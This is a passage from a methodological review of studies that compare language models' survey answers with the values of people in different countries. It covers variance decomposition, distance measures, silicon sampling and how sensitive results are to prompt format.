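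Now pick two countries at random. The gap between their averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2+0.2}$, or 0.63, and its average size, ignoring direction, is about 0.50. Then pick one person from each country. The difference between the two people varies around the gap with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8+0.8}$, or 1.26. The probability that the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score is

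$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.50}{1.26}\right) \approx 0.65$$

where $\Phi$ is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. So the person from the higher-scoring country outscores the other about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if countries made no difference.

Averaging over every possible pair of countries gives almost the same result, and a formula that works for any between-country share $\rho$:

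$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

| Between-country share | How often the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% |

Real answers don't follow a bell curve, but the result is close to what a bell curve would give. In the earlier comparison of Americans and Germans on homosexuality, the German was more accepting in about half of the pairs, and the two people gave the same answer in about a quarter. If we split the ties evenly, the German counts as more accepting in 62% of pairs.

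When the gap between two countries' average scores is typical in size, their bell curves overlap by about 78%. In *Human values and value instantiations*, Hanel (2016) compared nations and other groups on 22 variables, using data from 86,272 people. He found that groups are often more similar than different, even when the difference between them is one researchers conventionally call large.

Country is still informative when two countries are far apart. If one country's average is two standard deviations of country averages above the world average and another's is two below, a randomly chosen person from the first will score higher than one from the second 92% of the time, even when only 20% of the variation is between countries. The 20% describes the whole set of countries, so it doesn't show that people from two countries at opposite ends, such as Finland and Jordan, barely differ.

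If differences between countries account for 20% of the variance in people's answers, knowing a user's country reduces a developer's typical error in predicting that user's answers by only about 11%.

### Small differences on many questions

Defenders of country averages can reply that several small differences, each on a different question, can add up to a distinctive national profile. Similarly, a doctor may recognise an illness from a set of symptoms that are each common on their own.

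To see how much this helps, take ten questions on which two countries differ by the typical gap, 0.56 within-country standard deviations. Score each question so that the same country has the higher average, then add up each person's scores. If answers to different questions have a correlation of $r$ within each country, the probability that the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher total is

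$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{10 \times 0.56}{\sqrt{2\,(10 + 90\,r)}}\right)$$

When the answers are unrelated ($r = 0$), this comes to about 90%. It falls to 82% when $r$ is 0.1 and to 74% when $r$ is 0.3, because related questions partly repeat the same information. All three are above the 65% for a single question.

Regional data give some support to this reply. Minkov and Hofstede reported in 2012 that when they grouped regions by average values, regions of the same nation tended to fall into the same group. Taras and colleagues modelled their analysis partly on that work, but grouped people by occupation, class and other characteristics as well as by geography.

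The reply shows that nations have recognisable profiles, but not that compatriots agree with one another, because people reach high totals in different ways, one by being devout and another by distrusting strangers. On any one of the ten questions, the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher only about 65% of the time. A profile matters for language models only if people in some countries agree with a model more than people in others do when researchers add up many questions.

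### Who agrees with the models in Europe

Wightman and colleagues made that comparison in a paper published in August 2026. They used the 11th round of the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered in 2023 and 2024. The questions covered subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and homosexuality, and included the 21 short descriptions of people with different values. The researchers dropped eight items that at least one model refused to answer in all 20 attempts.

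The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They counted one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. Average agreement ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. Groups that agreed more with one model mostly agreed more with the others, so the researchers averaged the gaps between groups over all ten.

| Groups compared | Gap in average agreement |
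|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria (the highest and lowest countries) | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who find their household income most and least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a question with six possible answers, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is just over half a point, and the gap between income groups is less than a quarter of a point.

Agreement also rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. Unemployed people, religious people and people with little interest in politics tended to agree less than average. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and homosexuality may explain the lower agreement among religious people, because most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer.

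The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is wider than any of the gaps between social groups, which supports the case for comparing countries. But the comparison is uneven, because the highest and lowest of 30 countries are likely to be farther apart than the highest and lowest of a few income groups.

The link that Atari and colleagues reported between national internet use and similarity to GPT may not hold among individuals. In Wightman and colleagues' study, people who spent the most time online agreed with the models more than average, but so did those who spent the least. This isn't a firm result, because more than a fifth of respondents had no usable answer about their internet use.

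### Country against fifteen social characteristics

To compare the influence of country and social position, Wightman and colleagues tried to predict each person's agreement with each language model from country alone, from 15 social characteristics alone, and from both together. The characteristics included income, education, occupation, religion, age group and the kind of place where people lived. To avoid overstating the accuracy of the predictions, the researchers tested them on respondents they had left out when fitting the statistical models.

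Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in agreement, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics combined. Country and social characteristics together explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so most of the variation was among people who shared both a country and the same social characteristics.

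These percentages refer to agreement with a model, not to values. If a model's answer is 5, a country where everyone answers 3 and a country where everyone answers 7 agree with it equally, although they disagree with each other.

The results also give some support to the claim that agreement with models is higher for individual Swedes than for individual Bulgarians. The standard deviation of the country averages was about 0.025 for a typical model. If country explains 15% to 22% of the variation and agreement follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen Swede would have higher agreement with the model than a randomly chosen Bulgarian in roughly 85% to 90% of pairs. For two countries chosen at random, the figure would be about 63% to 66%. A claim about individuals can therefore be much more reliable when it compares countries at opposite ends of a ranking than when it compares countries near the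 middle.

Country might matter only because countries have different mixes of people. Sweden may have more graduates than Bulgaria, for example, and graduates agree more with the models everywhere. To test this, Wightman and colleagues made the countries' social compositions similar by giving extra weight to respondents whose characteristics were common in the whole sample but unusual in their own country.

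The differences between countries barely shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest fall was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143, and for six of the ten models the change was small enough to be due to chance. This is the study's strongest evidence for using countries as a unit of comparison. It also counts against the idea that countries differ only because they have different mixes of occupations and classes, at least in Europe.

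After the reweighting, countries still differed noticeably in religious denomination, which was the social characteristic with the widest gap in agreement. Some of the remaining country differences could therefore be religious. Israel's position also changed considerably depending on how the researchers treated respondents who were very unusual for their country.

Allowing the effects of social characteristics to differ between countries improved the predictions only moderately. The social pattern seems much the same across Europe, with richer and more educated people agreeing more with the models in most places. A ranking of countries does not show this pattern, which is the critics' objection.

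### Abstract values and practical opinions

When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 descriptions of people's values, country explained a much smaller share of the variation than before for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5. Its share also fell relative to that of social characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the clear exception, country still explained far more than social characteristics did.

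The descriptions concern broad aims, such as being successful or caring for nature. The full set of questions also includes one about whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same right to adopt as straight couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions like this may reflect a country's political climate and media. Two people could both value understanding those who are different from them and still disagree about adoption.

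This fits the earlier findings. Fischer and Schwartz found broad agreement about values across countries, and Palikot and colleagues found the largest national differences in opinions about sexuality. The evidence therefore favours the critics on abstract values, but the defenders have a better case on contested public questions. A researcher who reports a model's "cultural values" without saying which kind of question was asked omits information that could change the conclusion.

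### Extreme answers and other limits

Wightman and colleagues also checked whether differences in how people use the scale could explain their results. They measured the average distance of each respondent's answers from the midpoint and compared it with the respondent's agreement with each model. They then calculated each respondent's agreement with an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Agreement with this model depends only on how strongly people answer, because its answers favor neither side.

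Groups differed in their agreement with the imaginary model, but these differences could not explain the main results. The exceptions are models that often choose middle answers, such as Mistral Large. People who gave more extreme answers had lower agreement scores with these models, so answering style could explain some of the apparent disagreement. The check doesn't cover the habit of agreeing with survey questions regardless of their content, or the effect of an interviewer.

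The researchers also repeated the analysis with random selections from each model's 20 answers. The agreement scores changed, but the gaps between groups stayed much the same. The researchers didn't vary the wording of the prompts. They used only English, so the results don't show whether asking in Bulgarian would have brought the models' answers closer to those of Bulgarians.

The sample's restriction to Europe and Israel probably affects the percentages most. It excluded Jordan and Ethiopia, which were among the places farthest from OpenAI's models in the worldwide studies. Adding countries like these would probably raise the share of variation that country explains, and could also change which social groups agree most with the models.

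## Whether matching a country's average means matching its people

In the example of countries A and B, a model matched country A's average exactly, although only one person there gave the same answer as the model. A few lines of algebra are enough to derive the rule that links a model's distance from a country's average to its distance from the country's people.

### Distance from the average and distance from the people

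Suppose a country has $N$ respondents whose answers $h_1, \dots, h_N$ have the mean $\bar h$ and the variance $s^2$, and a model answers $m$. We can split the gap between the model and any one respondent at the mean:

$$m - h_i = (m - \bar h) + (\bar h - h_i)$$

Squaring both sides gives three terms:

$$(m - h_i)^2 = (m - \bar h)^2 + 2(m-\bar h)(\bar h - h_i) + (\bar h - h_i)^2$$

Now average over all the respondents. The first term is the same for everyone. The middle term disappears, because people's distances above and below their own mean cancel out. The last term averages to the variance, which leaves

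$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m-h_i)^2 = (m-\bar h)^2 + s^2$$

The left side is the model's average squared distance from the people. The right side is the model's squared distance from their average, plus a quantity that does not depend on the model.

In a split country, half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. The mean is 5.5 and everyone is 4.5 points from it, so the variance is 20.25. In a moderate country, half answer 6 and half answer 8, so the mean is 7 and the variance is 1. A model answers 6.

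| | Split country | Moderate country |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the average | 0.25 | 1 |
| Within-country variance | 20.25 | 1 |
| Average squared distance from the people | 20.5 | 2 |

A ranking by averages puts the split country first, even though nobody there answered within three points of the model and half the people in the moderate country gave the same answer as the model.

Real data can produce the same reversal. On the homosexuality question, the variance is about 11.6 among the Americans and 9.5 among the Germans. A model that answered 7 would be 0.5 from the American mean and almost 0.9 from the German one, so ranking by distance from the mean would put the United States first. But its average squared distance from individual respondents would be 11.9 for the Americans and 10.2 for the Germans, which would put Germany first. The two rankings disagree only for answers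 between about 6.4 and 7.2.

The identity also explains why bland answers score well. The average squared distance between two people picked at random from the same country is $2s^2$, which is 40.5 in the split country. A model that answers 6 has an average squared distance of 20.5 from those people, so it counts as closer to them than they are to one another, even though none of them holds a view near 6.

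Squaring gives extra weight to large disagreements, so a different measure can favour a different answer. If we use unsquared distances instead, a model that answers 8 is almost exactly on the German average but differs from individual Germans by 2.5 points on average. A model that answers 10 is 2.1 points from both the German average and, on average, individual Germans, because 57% of them chose 10. By this measure, 10 is closer to the people even though it is further from their average. With squared distances, 8 is the better answer (9.5 against 14.1). Anyone who claims that a model agrees with Germans therefore has to decide whether one large disagreement is worse than several small ones.

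### What comparing distributions fixes

Durmus and colleagues compare whole answer distributions, which solves the problem of the split country. A model that always answers 6 gives an answer that nobody in the split country gives, so its Jensen-Shannon similarity to that country is 0. Its similarity to the moderate country is 0.44, so the measure correctly ranks the moderate country as closer to the model.

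But this comparison scores a model as if it were a population, so a model that always gives the same answer does badly. Suppose one model always answers 10 on the homosexuality question, and another picks its answers at random in the same proportions as the Americans. Here is how they compare with the Germans:

| | Similarity with Germany | Chance of giving the same answer as a random German |
|---|---|---|
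| Always answers 10 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Answers at random in American proportions | 0.80 | 25% |

The model with the much higher similarity score agrees with individual Germans less than half as often as the first model. The first model's low score is fair if a researcher wants the model to stand in for the German population, since the model leaves out the views of 43% of Germans. But the score is misleading as a measure of agreement, because a German who firmly believes that 10 is the right answer would also score 0.49.

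The Wasserstein distance helps somewhat because it takes account of the order of the options. It is the average number of points by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a model with one fixed answer, this is the average distance between that answer and people's answers, which is 4.5 points for the split country and 1 for the moderate one. But the measure still penalizes a model for giving only one answer. No fixed answer can get closer than 2.1 points to the Germans' answers, whereas a model that answered at random in the same proportions as Germans would score 0.

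Researchers can also ask a model for the percentages directly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that this worked much better than collecting single answers. On World Values Survey questions, the divergence from the human distributions (0 is a perfect match) was about 0.04 when models stated a distribution and between 0.23 and 0.38 when they gave single answers. The same models did no better than simple statistical baselines, and usually did worse, at guessing what a particular person had answered. Asking for percentages also tests what a model knows about a population, so a model could correctly report that 57% of Germans choose 10 but choose 3 itself.

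### Links between answers

Matching a country perfectly on each question doesn't determine how the answers combine, which is why the method of bounds gave such wide ranges. For example, if half of a country says yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, and 40% of the people say yes to only one of them, the correlation between the answers is 0.2. A model that says yes to both questions in half of its runs and no to both in the other half matches the country on each question, but its answers have a correlation of 1, and it never expresses the mixed views that 40% of the people hold.

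Libovický tested four small open-weight models for this problem (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in a single conversation, so one run corresponds to one respondent. Repeating the run with some randomness produces a sample of such respondents. Libovický correlated the answers to every pair of questions across runs, and did the same across real respondents in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. The self-correlation distance measures how much two of these correlation tables differ, using the Frobenius norm to combine the differences in all the cells into one number.

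The results below are for English prompts that asked the models to reason before answering.

| Compared with the United States | Squared difference from the averages | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.009 | 0.79 |
| Germany | 0.016 | 0.78 |
| Iran | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| Mistral | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.059 | 1.29 |

Mistral's average answers were closer to the Americans' than the Iranians' were, and closer than those of any other setup. But its answers correlated with one another differently from those of any of the six populations. Its self-correlation distance from the populations ranged from 1.56 to 1.78, while the largest distance between any two populations was 0.95.

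The main difference was that Mistral's answers were too consistent. People who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be somewhat more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Mistral's answers followed tendencies of this kind more strictly. The overall strength of its correlations was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for the Americans. The self-correlation distance must be at least the difference between these figures, 1.14, so Mistral would have fallen outside the human range even if all its correlations had run in the same directions as the Americans'.

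The design may have added to this consistency, because a model that answers all 143 questions in one conversation has its earlier answers in its context. Human respondents remember their earlier answers too, though less exactly. Libovický also makes the strong assumption that a run of a model corresponds to a person, by analogy with the idea that a language model contains many different agents.

LLaMA 3 was less rigid when it gave bare numbers without reasoning. Its answers were only weakly linked, and its self-correlation distance from China was 0.93, just inside the human range. Across all the setups, closer averages tended to go with less human-like links between answers (a correlation of −0.39), but this pattern came from Mistral and LLaMA 3. For EuroLLM and Qwen, the relationship was weak and ran in the opposite direction. Matching a country's averages therefore doesn't guarantee realistic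 links, but it doesn't necessarily make them less realistic either.

### One likeliest answer or many samples

Libovický's best result also depended on how the model produced its text. In greedy decoding, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to zero, a model always takes the most likely next piece of text. In sampling, it draws the next piece at random according to the probabilities. With the same prompt, Mistral's squared difference from the American averages was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding, the latter about four times the difference between the United States and Iran.

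Sampling brought the English-language averages closer to the American ones in all eight combinations of model and prompt, although the improvement was sometimes small. For EuroLLM with reasoning, the difference fell only from 0.130 to 0.125. Libovický also compared whole distributions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also 0 for a perfect match. By this measure, sampling did better in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was LLaMA 3 without reasoning, where the divergence rose from 1.71 to 2.99.

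Having the model reason first could help or hurt. It cut Mistral's difference from 0.041 to 0.022 with sampling, but doubled it from 0.094 to 0.188 with greedy decoding. The reasoning in a single reply may lead to a conclusion that the model reaches only some of the time.

Libovický found that the squared difference stabilized after about 100 samples and that the Kullback-Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Most of the twenty-five earlier studies in the paper's survey used between one and ten samples. This makes the distances hard to compare between studies, though their rankings may still be right, since a method that puts a model too far from every country can still get the order right.

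### Playing the people of thirty countries

Researchers can also try to match the people directly. In "silicon sampling", they give a model a real survey respondent's profile, have it answer as that person, and repeat this for thousands of respondents. If the method works, the simulated answers should match both the individuals' answers and the country averages. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, measured both kinds of match for the same people.

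Wang took 685 respondents from each of the 30 countries in the 11th round of the European Social Survey and had two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions as each of them. The fullest profiles had 20 characteristics, including education, income and political orientation. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated averages with the 30 real ones, then took the median over the questions. Qwen did better than Llama, and these are its results:

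| What the profile contained | Median correlation with country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 characteristics | 0.44 |

The accuracy of the model's averages depended almost entirely on whether it was given the country's name. Given only a respondent's age and gender, the model produced averages that had no useful relationship to the real ones. Once the country was included, adding age and gender made no difference to accuracy, and adding people's politics, or their education and income, made the averages worse.

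Wang also put the wrong country's name in respondents' profiles. On the questions whose scales ran in the same direction as their wording, the median correlation was 0.56 with the right name in a full profile, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. So the model was responding to the particular country and not just to the presence of a name. The correlation of 0.40 without a name probably comes from clues elsewhere in the profile, because countries differ in their mix of education, marital status and main activity. A simple classifier identified the country from the rest of the profile 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

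The models' answers barely matched those of individuals. Within countries, the median correlation between a person's real answers and the model's answers as that person was at most 0.028 in the main experiment, which tried two styles of prompt with each model. In a separate test on 22 of the questions, it rose to 0.079 when Wang labelled the ends of the answer scales in words. A regression on age, gender, years of education, income and left-right position reached 0.210. The profiles given to the model included all five characteristics, but the regression had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers. Even a correlation of 0.210 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so such characteristics reveal little about a person's opinions.

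When Wang reran the simulation, random differences between runs accounted for 95% of the variation that the model produced within a country. The model was asked to play 685 different Germans, but in effect it played one German 685 times, with some noise. Even with that noise, the spread of its answers within countries was only about 60% of the real spread.

A good match with a country's averages didn't predict a good match with its people. Across the 42 questions, the correlation between the model's averages and the real ones was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. But at the individual level, Switzerland scored 0.014 and Israel scored 0.077, the best of all 30 countries. Of the 435 pairs of countries, 232, or slightly more than half, came out in opposite orders on the two measures.

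### Neighbours as a yardstick

The model's correlation of 0.52 with country averages is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that uses no language model ranked the countries about as well. Wang estimated each country's average from the averages of the other countries in its region, which gave a median correlation of 0.55. These estimates were also much closer to the actual values. On scales stretched to run from 0 to 1, their typical error was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the model with full profiles, and they were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

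The correlation does not detect these errors because it measures only whether the averages rise and fall together. If the real averages in three countries are 3, 5 and 7, and a model's are 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4, the correlation is 1, even though the model's averages are too high overall and too close together. Wang's model had both errors. Its averages were too high in every country, from 0.36 points in Finland to 1.40 in Bulgaria, and the differences between countries were only about 28% of their real size. Lin's concordance coefficient, which also penalises errors in level and spread, had a median of 0.036.

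The neighbours' average requires survey data from the region, which a researcher may not have. A model's rough ranking could still be useful then, and Wang accepts exploratory rankings on questions that have done well in an outside test. Some of the model's errors came from reversing the numerical answer scales.

Wang concludes that the country's name activates a "country-level assumption", a single expectation about the place that doesn't change when the model is given details about the respondent. This fits the results well, but the experiment can't show where the expectation comes from. A model could produce the same averages whether it had learned real survey results or what people say about Bulgarians.

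### Larger models and the trade-off between people and crowds

Wang's models were far behind the best ones available in 2026. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, tested stronger ones on attitudes to AI, using a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of the 27 European Union countries. Their profiles were also richer. Besides the usual characteristics they included trust in institutions, interest in politics and experience with AI at work. For comparison, the researchers trained statistical models on the real answers and tested them on people left out of the training. These are the results for an index of general attitudes, based on 10,935 people:

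| | Correlation with individuals | Average squared error | Spread relative to real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (trained on real answers) | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.33 |

The correlation of about 0.4 that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found is much higher than Wang's 0.028, but the two aren't directly comparable. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues pooled all the countries, so their correlations include differences between countries as well as within them. A profile that mentions someone's trust in institutions also reveals more about their opinions than age and income do. Still, for two of their study's three indices, all four models put age and education groups in nearly the right order, so Wang's near-zero result doesn't apply to every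 model and every profile.

The language models did worse than the trained models on all three indices. The table also implies that guessing the overall average for everybody would have given a squared error of about 0.34, and only Claude's error was clearly lower.

Claude had the smallest error of the four language models, but its answers were also the least varied. GPT-4.1 mini's answers had a more realistic spread and were further from the individuals. This is partly unavoidable. The best guess about a person, judged by squared error, is the average answer among people with the same profile, and a set of such guesses leaves out all the disagreement among those people. The law of total variance, which D'Ecclesiis and colleagues use to make this point, is

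$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

where $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ is their profile. The first term on the right is the spread of the best guesses, and the second is the disagreement among people with identical profiles.

If the best guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the real answers, they have half the real spread, and their average squared error is 75% of the total variance. Adding enough random noise to restore the full spread would double the error to 150%, which is worse than guessing the overall average for everyone. A simulation can therefore look like a realistic crowd but represent each person in it badly, or the other way round.

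*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) examined simulations of 340 Americans' answers about vaccines. For one of two attitudes, more formal prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6 agree more closely with the individuals but made its overall distribution of answers less accurate. The other two models did not show this pattern.

Outside Europe, the evidence comes from somewhat older models. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries on a ten-point scale. The models' average errors were between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. The models were given each person's country, but their predictions varied far too little between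 countries. After allowing for income, health and other individual characteristics, countries' actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level.

Giving a model more information about people's actual opinions seems to help more than giving it a longer list of their characteristics. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found substantial gains when the most capable models received real answers from the same survey. Wang cites an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which models given people's own interviews or survey answers reproduced their responses 82% to 86% as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later. But a researcher who has to interview each person first is no longer relying on a country's average.

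### Everyday norms in ninety societies

Predicting individuals is hard, and a defender of country averages may say it is the wrong test. Estimating the average itself is easier. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that task in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*.

In the human data, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do something in a particular situation, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations, and the scale ran from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give.

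The models made societies look too much alike. The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was between 43% and 49% of the standard deviation in the survey, or between 47% and 54% after the researchers removed the survey's sampling noise. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios more widely than people did, so a general reluctance to use the ends of the scale does not explain the similarity between societies.

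The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the typical scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33. Within a society, the correlation across scenarios was between 0.83 and 0.87. The models' estimates therefore captured which behaviours people everywhere find more acceptable much better than they captured how societies differ. Reporting only the higher figure would overstate the models' knowledge of each culture.

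Correlations across societies varied widely by behaviour. GPT-5's averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did best on behaviour that many respondents considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about how societies differ on such behaviour, which would give models more to learn from, but they treat this as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

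The survey wasn't representative of whole populations, since 70% of the respondents in the average society were students. This is the study's main weakness, but it probably doesn't explain the result. When the researchers had GPT-5 estimate the views of university students and compared them with the students' actual ratings, the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Asking in the local language helped all four models somewhat but didn't remove the problem.

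*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a similar shortfall on broader values. When models answered as people from a particular country, their answers moved only part of the way to that country's position and varied much less than real people's. But models can also overshoot, as one did when playing a Russian in the GlobalOpinionQA study.

### When nobody is named

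Most headlines about whose values a model reflects concern its default answers, which neither Wang nor D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tested. A default answer is the same for every respondent, so it can't correlate with individuals' answers, and Wang's result for individuals has no direct counterpart for default answers. The explanation for the match with country averages doesn't apply either, because the match in Wang's experiment came from the country's name, and a default prompt doesn't name a country.

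The distance identity still applies, because it holds for any answer, however the model arrives at it. An answer close to a country's average is therefore not necessarily close to the answers of its people. Wightman and colleagues, who did test default answers, avoided this problem by measuring agreement with each respondent directly.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked their four models to rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society, and compared these default ratings with each model's own estimates for the 90 societies. For three models, the closest match was the estimate for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was Australia, with the United States second. The models' estimates for the United States were not especially typical of their estimates for other societies, so the default ratings were not close to the American ones because those were near the middle of the models' estimates.

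However, the default ratings did not match Americans' own survey answers especially closely. Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th for closeness of match, depending on the model. The default ratings were closer to how the models portrayed Americans than to how Americans answered.

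## Whether prompt wording, answer format and language decide the result

All of these comparisons assume that a model has a position, so that it would answer in much the same way if a researcher asked a little differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that studies of this kind rely on three assumptions: stability (a model's cultural lean doesn't depend on incidental details of the test), extrapolability (its closeness to a country on a few subjects predicts its closeness on others) and steerability (a prompt can make it represent a particular culture). They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and concluded that none of these assumptions holds in general.

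### The same question in a different format

One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four ordered options and complete data for 15 countries. The test varied whether the options ran from highest to lowest or from lowest to highest, and whether the models replied with a number or with the words of the option. These changes don't alter what the question means, but they often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

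The yardstick of 0.114 is fairly small. Neighbouring options are a third of the scale apart, so a model exceeds it if its answers move by one option, in the same direction, on slightly more than a third of the questions. But it is the right yardstick for ranking countries, because the ranking depends on differences this small.

A model's decisions might show a lean more reliably than its stated opinions, so Khan and colleagues also tested models on a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating had a very large effect on their preference between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770 on the paper's measure) and almost none on power distance (0.015). Switching between four, five and six answer options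 never had an effect above 0.088. Ratings on some dimensions also changed when the models judged the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. An applicant and an employer could reasonably want different things from a letter, though Khan and colleagues treat the change of role as trivial.

To test extrapolability, the researchers had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 13 countries, 65 in all. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions and measured how well the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 as they added more, though some of that rise is automatic, because using all six dimensions must reproduce the original grouping. Real countries' scores showed much the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to models. A country or model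 that resembles Finland on one of Hofstede's dimensions may not resemble it on another.

### How far a real person would be from the averages

In the steering test, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, and measured the distance between the models' answers and the countries' answers across all the questions. On average, this distance was 6.14 times the distance between two countries. An automatically optimized prompt, which included examples of real answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better proxy for a population than a model is.

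But GlobalOpinionQA contains only percentages for each country, so the "people" in this comparison are national averages, while the model picks one option per question as a respondent would. A real respondent would also be a long way from the averages. If $\rho$ is the between-country share of variation, that person's typical distance from the country averages, relative to the typical distance between two of those averages, is about

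$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-\rho}{2\rho}}$$

This comes to 1.7 when the share is 20% and 2.3 when it is 10%. A ratio of 1.94 is therefore roughly what an ordinary person would get, so it isn't evidence that the models answered unlike a human.

The ratio of 6.14 is much too large for this explanation and hard to reconcile with the 0.114 from the stability test. Even if two countries differed by only 0.114 on a typical question, that ratio would put the models about 0.7 away from them, on a scale with a range of only 1. Distances that large suggest a problem unrelated to culture, perhaps in how the models read the scales.

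### A neutral option

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known result from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose repeatedly between saving lives in different countries. From its choices, they inferred that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues asked about the same countries using a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison. When they removed that option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared.

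GPT-4o may still have a lean despite its neutral answers, and a tendency that shows only under a forced choice could matter when a system has to choose. But "the model breaks ties in favour of some countries" is a much weaker claim than "the model values their people more". Value surveys also differ in whether they allow a neutral answer. Hofstede's five-point scales have a middle option, but the ten-point scale for homosexuality doesn't, so a model can avoid taking sides on the first but not the second.

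Khan and colleagues say their results don't make survey comparisons fundamentally invalid, and that the three assumptions may hold in particular circumstances. Whether a format effect spoils a ranking of countries depends on the kind of error it causes.

### Errors that blur and errors that tilt

Some errors make a ranking blurry, and others tilt it towards particular countries. Suppose a model's usual answer is $m$ and a country's average is $h$. If the model's answers vary at random around $m$ with variance $v$, its expected squared distance from the country is

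$$E\left[(m+e-h)^2\right] = (m-h)^2 + v$$

where $e$ is the random part. Every country's score gets worse by the same amount, $v$, so the expected order stays the same. A single run may put two countries the wrong way round, but the researcher can fix that by asking more often.

Now suppose that the format moves every answer by a fixed amount, $b$. The squared distance becomes

$$(m+b-h)^2 = (m-h)^2 + 2b(m-h) + b^2$$

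The middle term depends on $h$, so some countries move closer and others move farther away. Repeating the question in the same format, even a thousand times, does not correct the resulting error in their order.

The American and German averages on homosexuality, 6.5 and 7.9, show the difference for a model that usually answers 7.5:

| | Squared distance from the United States | Squared distance from Germany |
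|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Random variation with a variance of 1.5 | 2.50 | 1.66 |
| Every answer one point lower | 0.00 | 1.96 |

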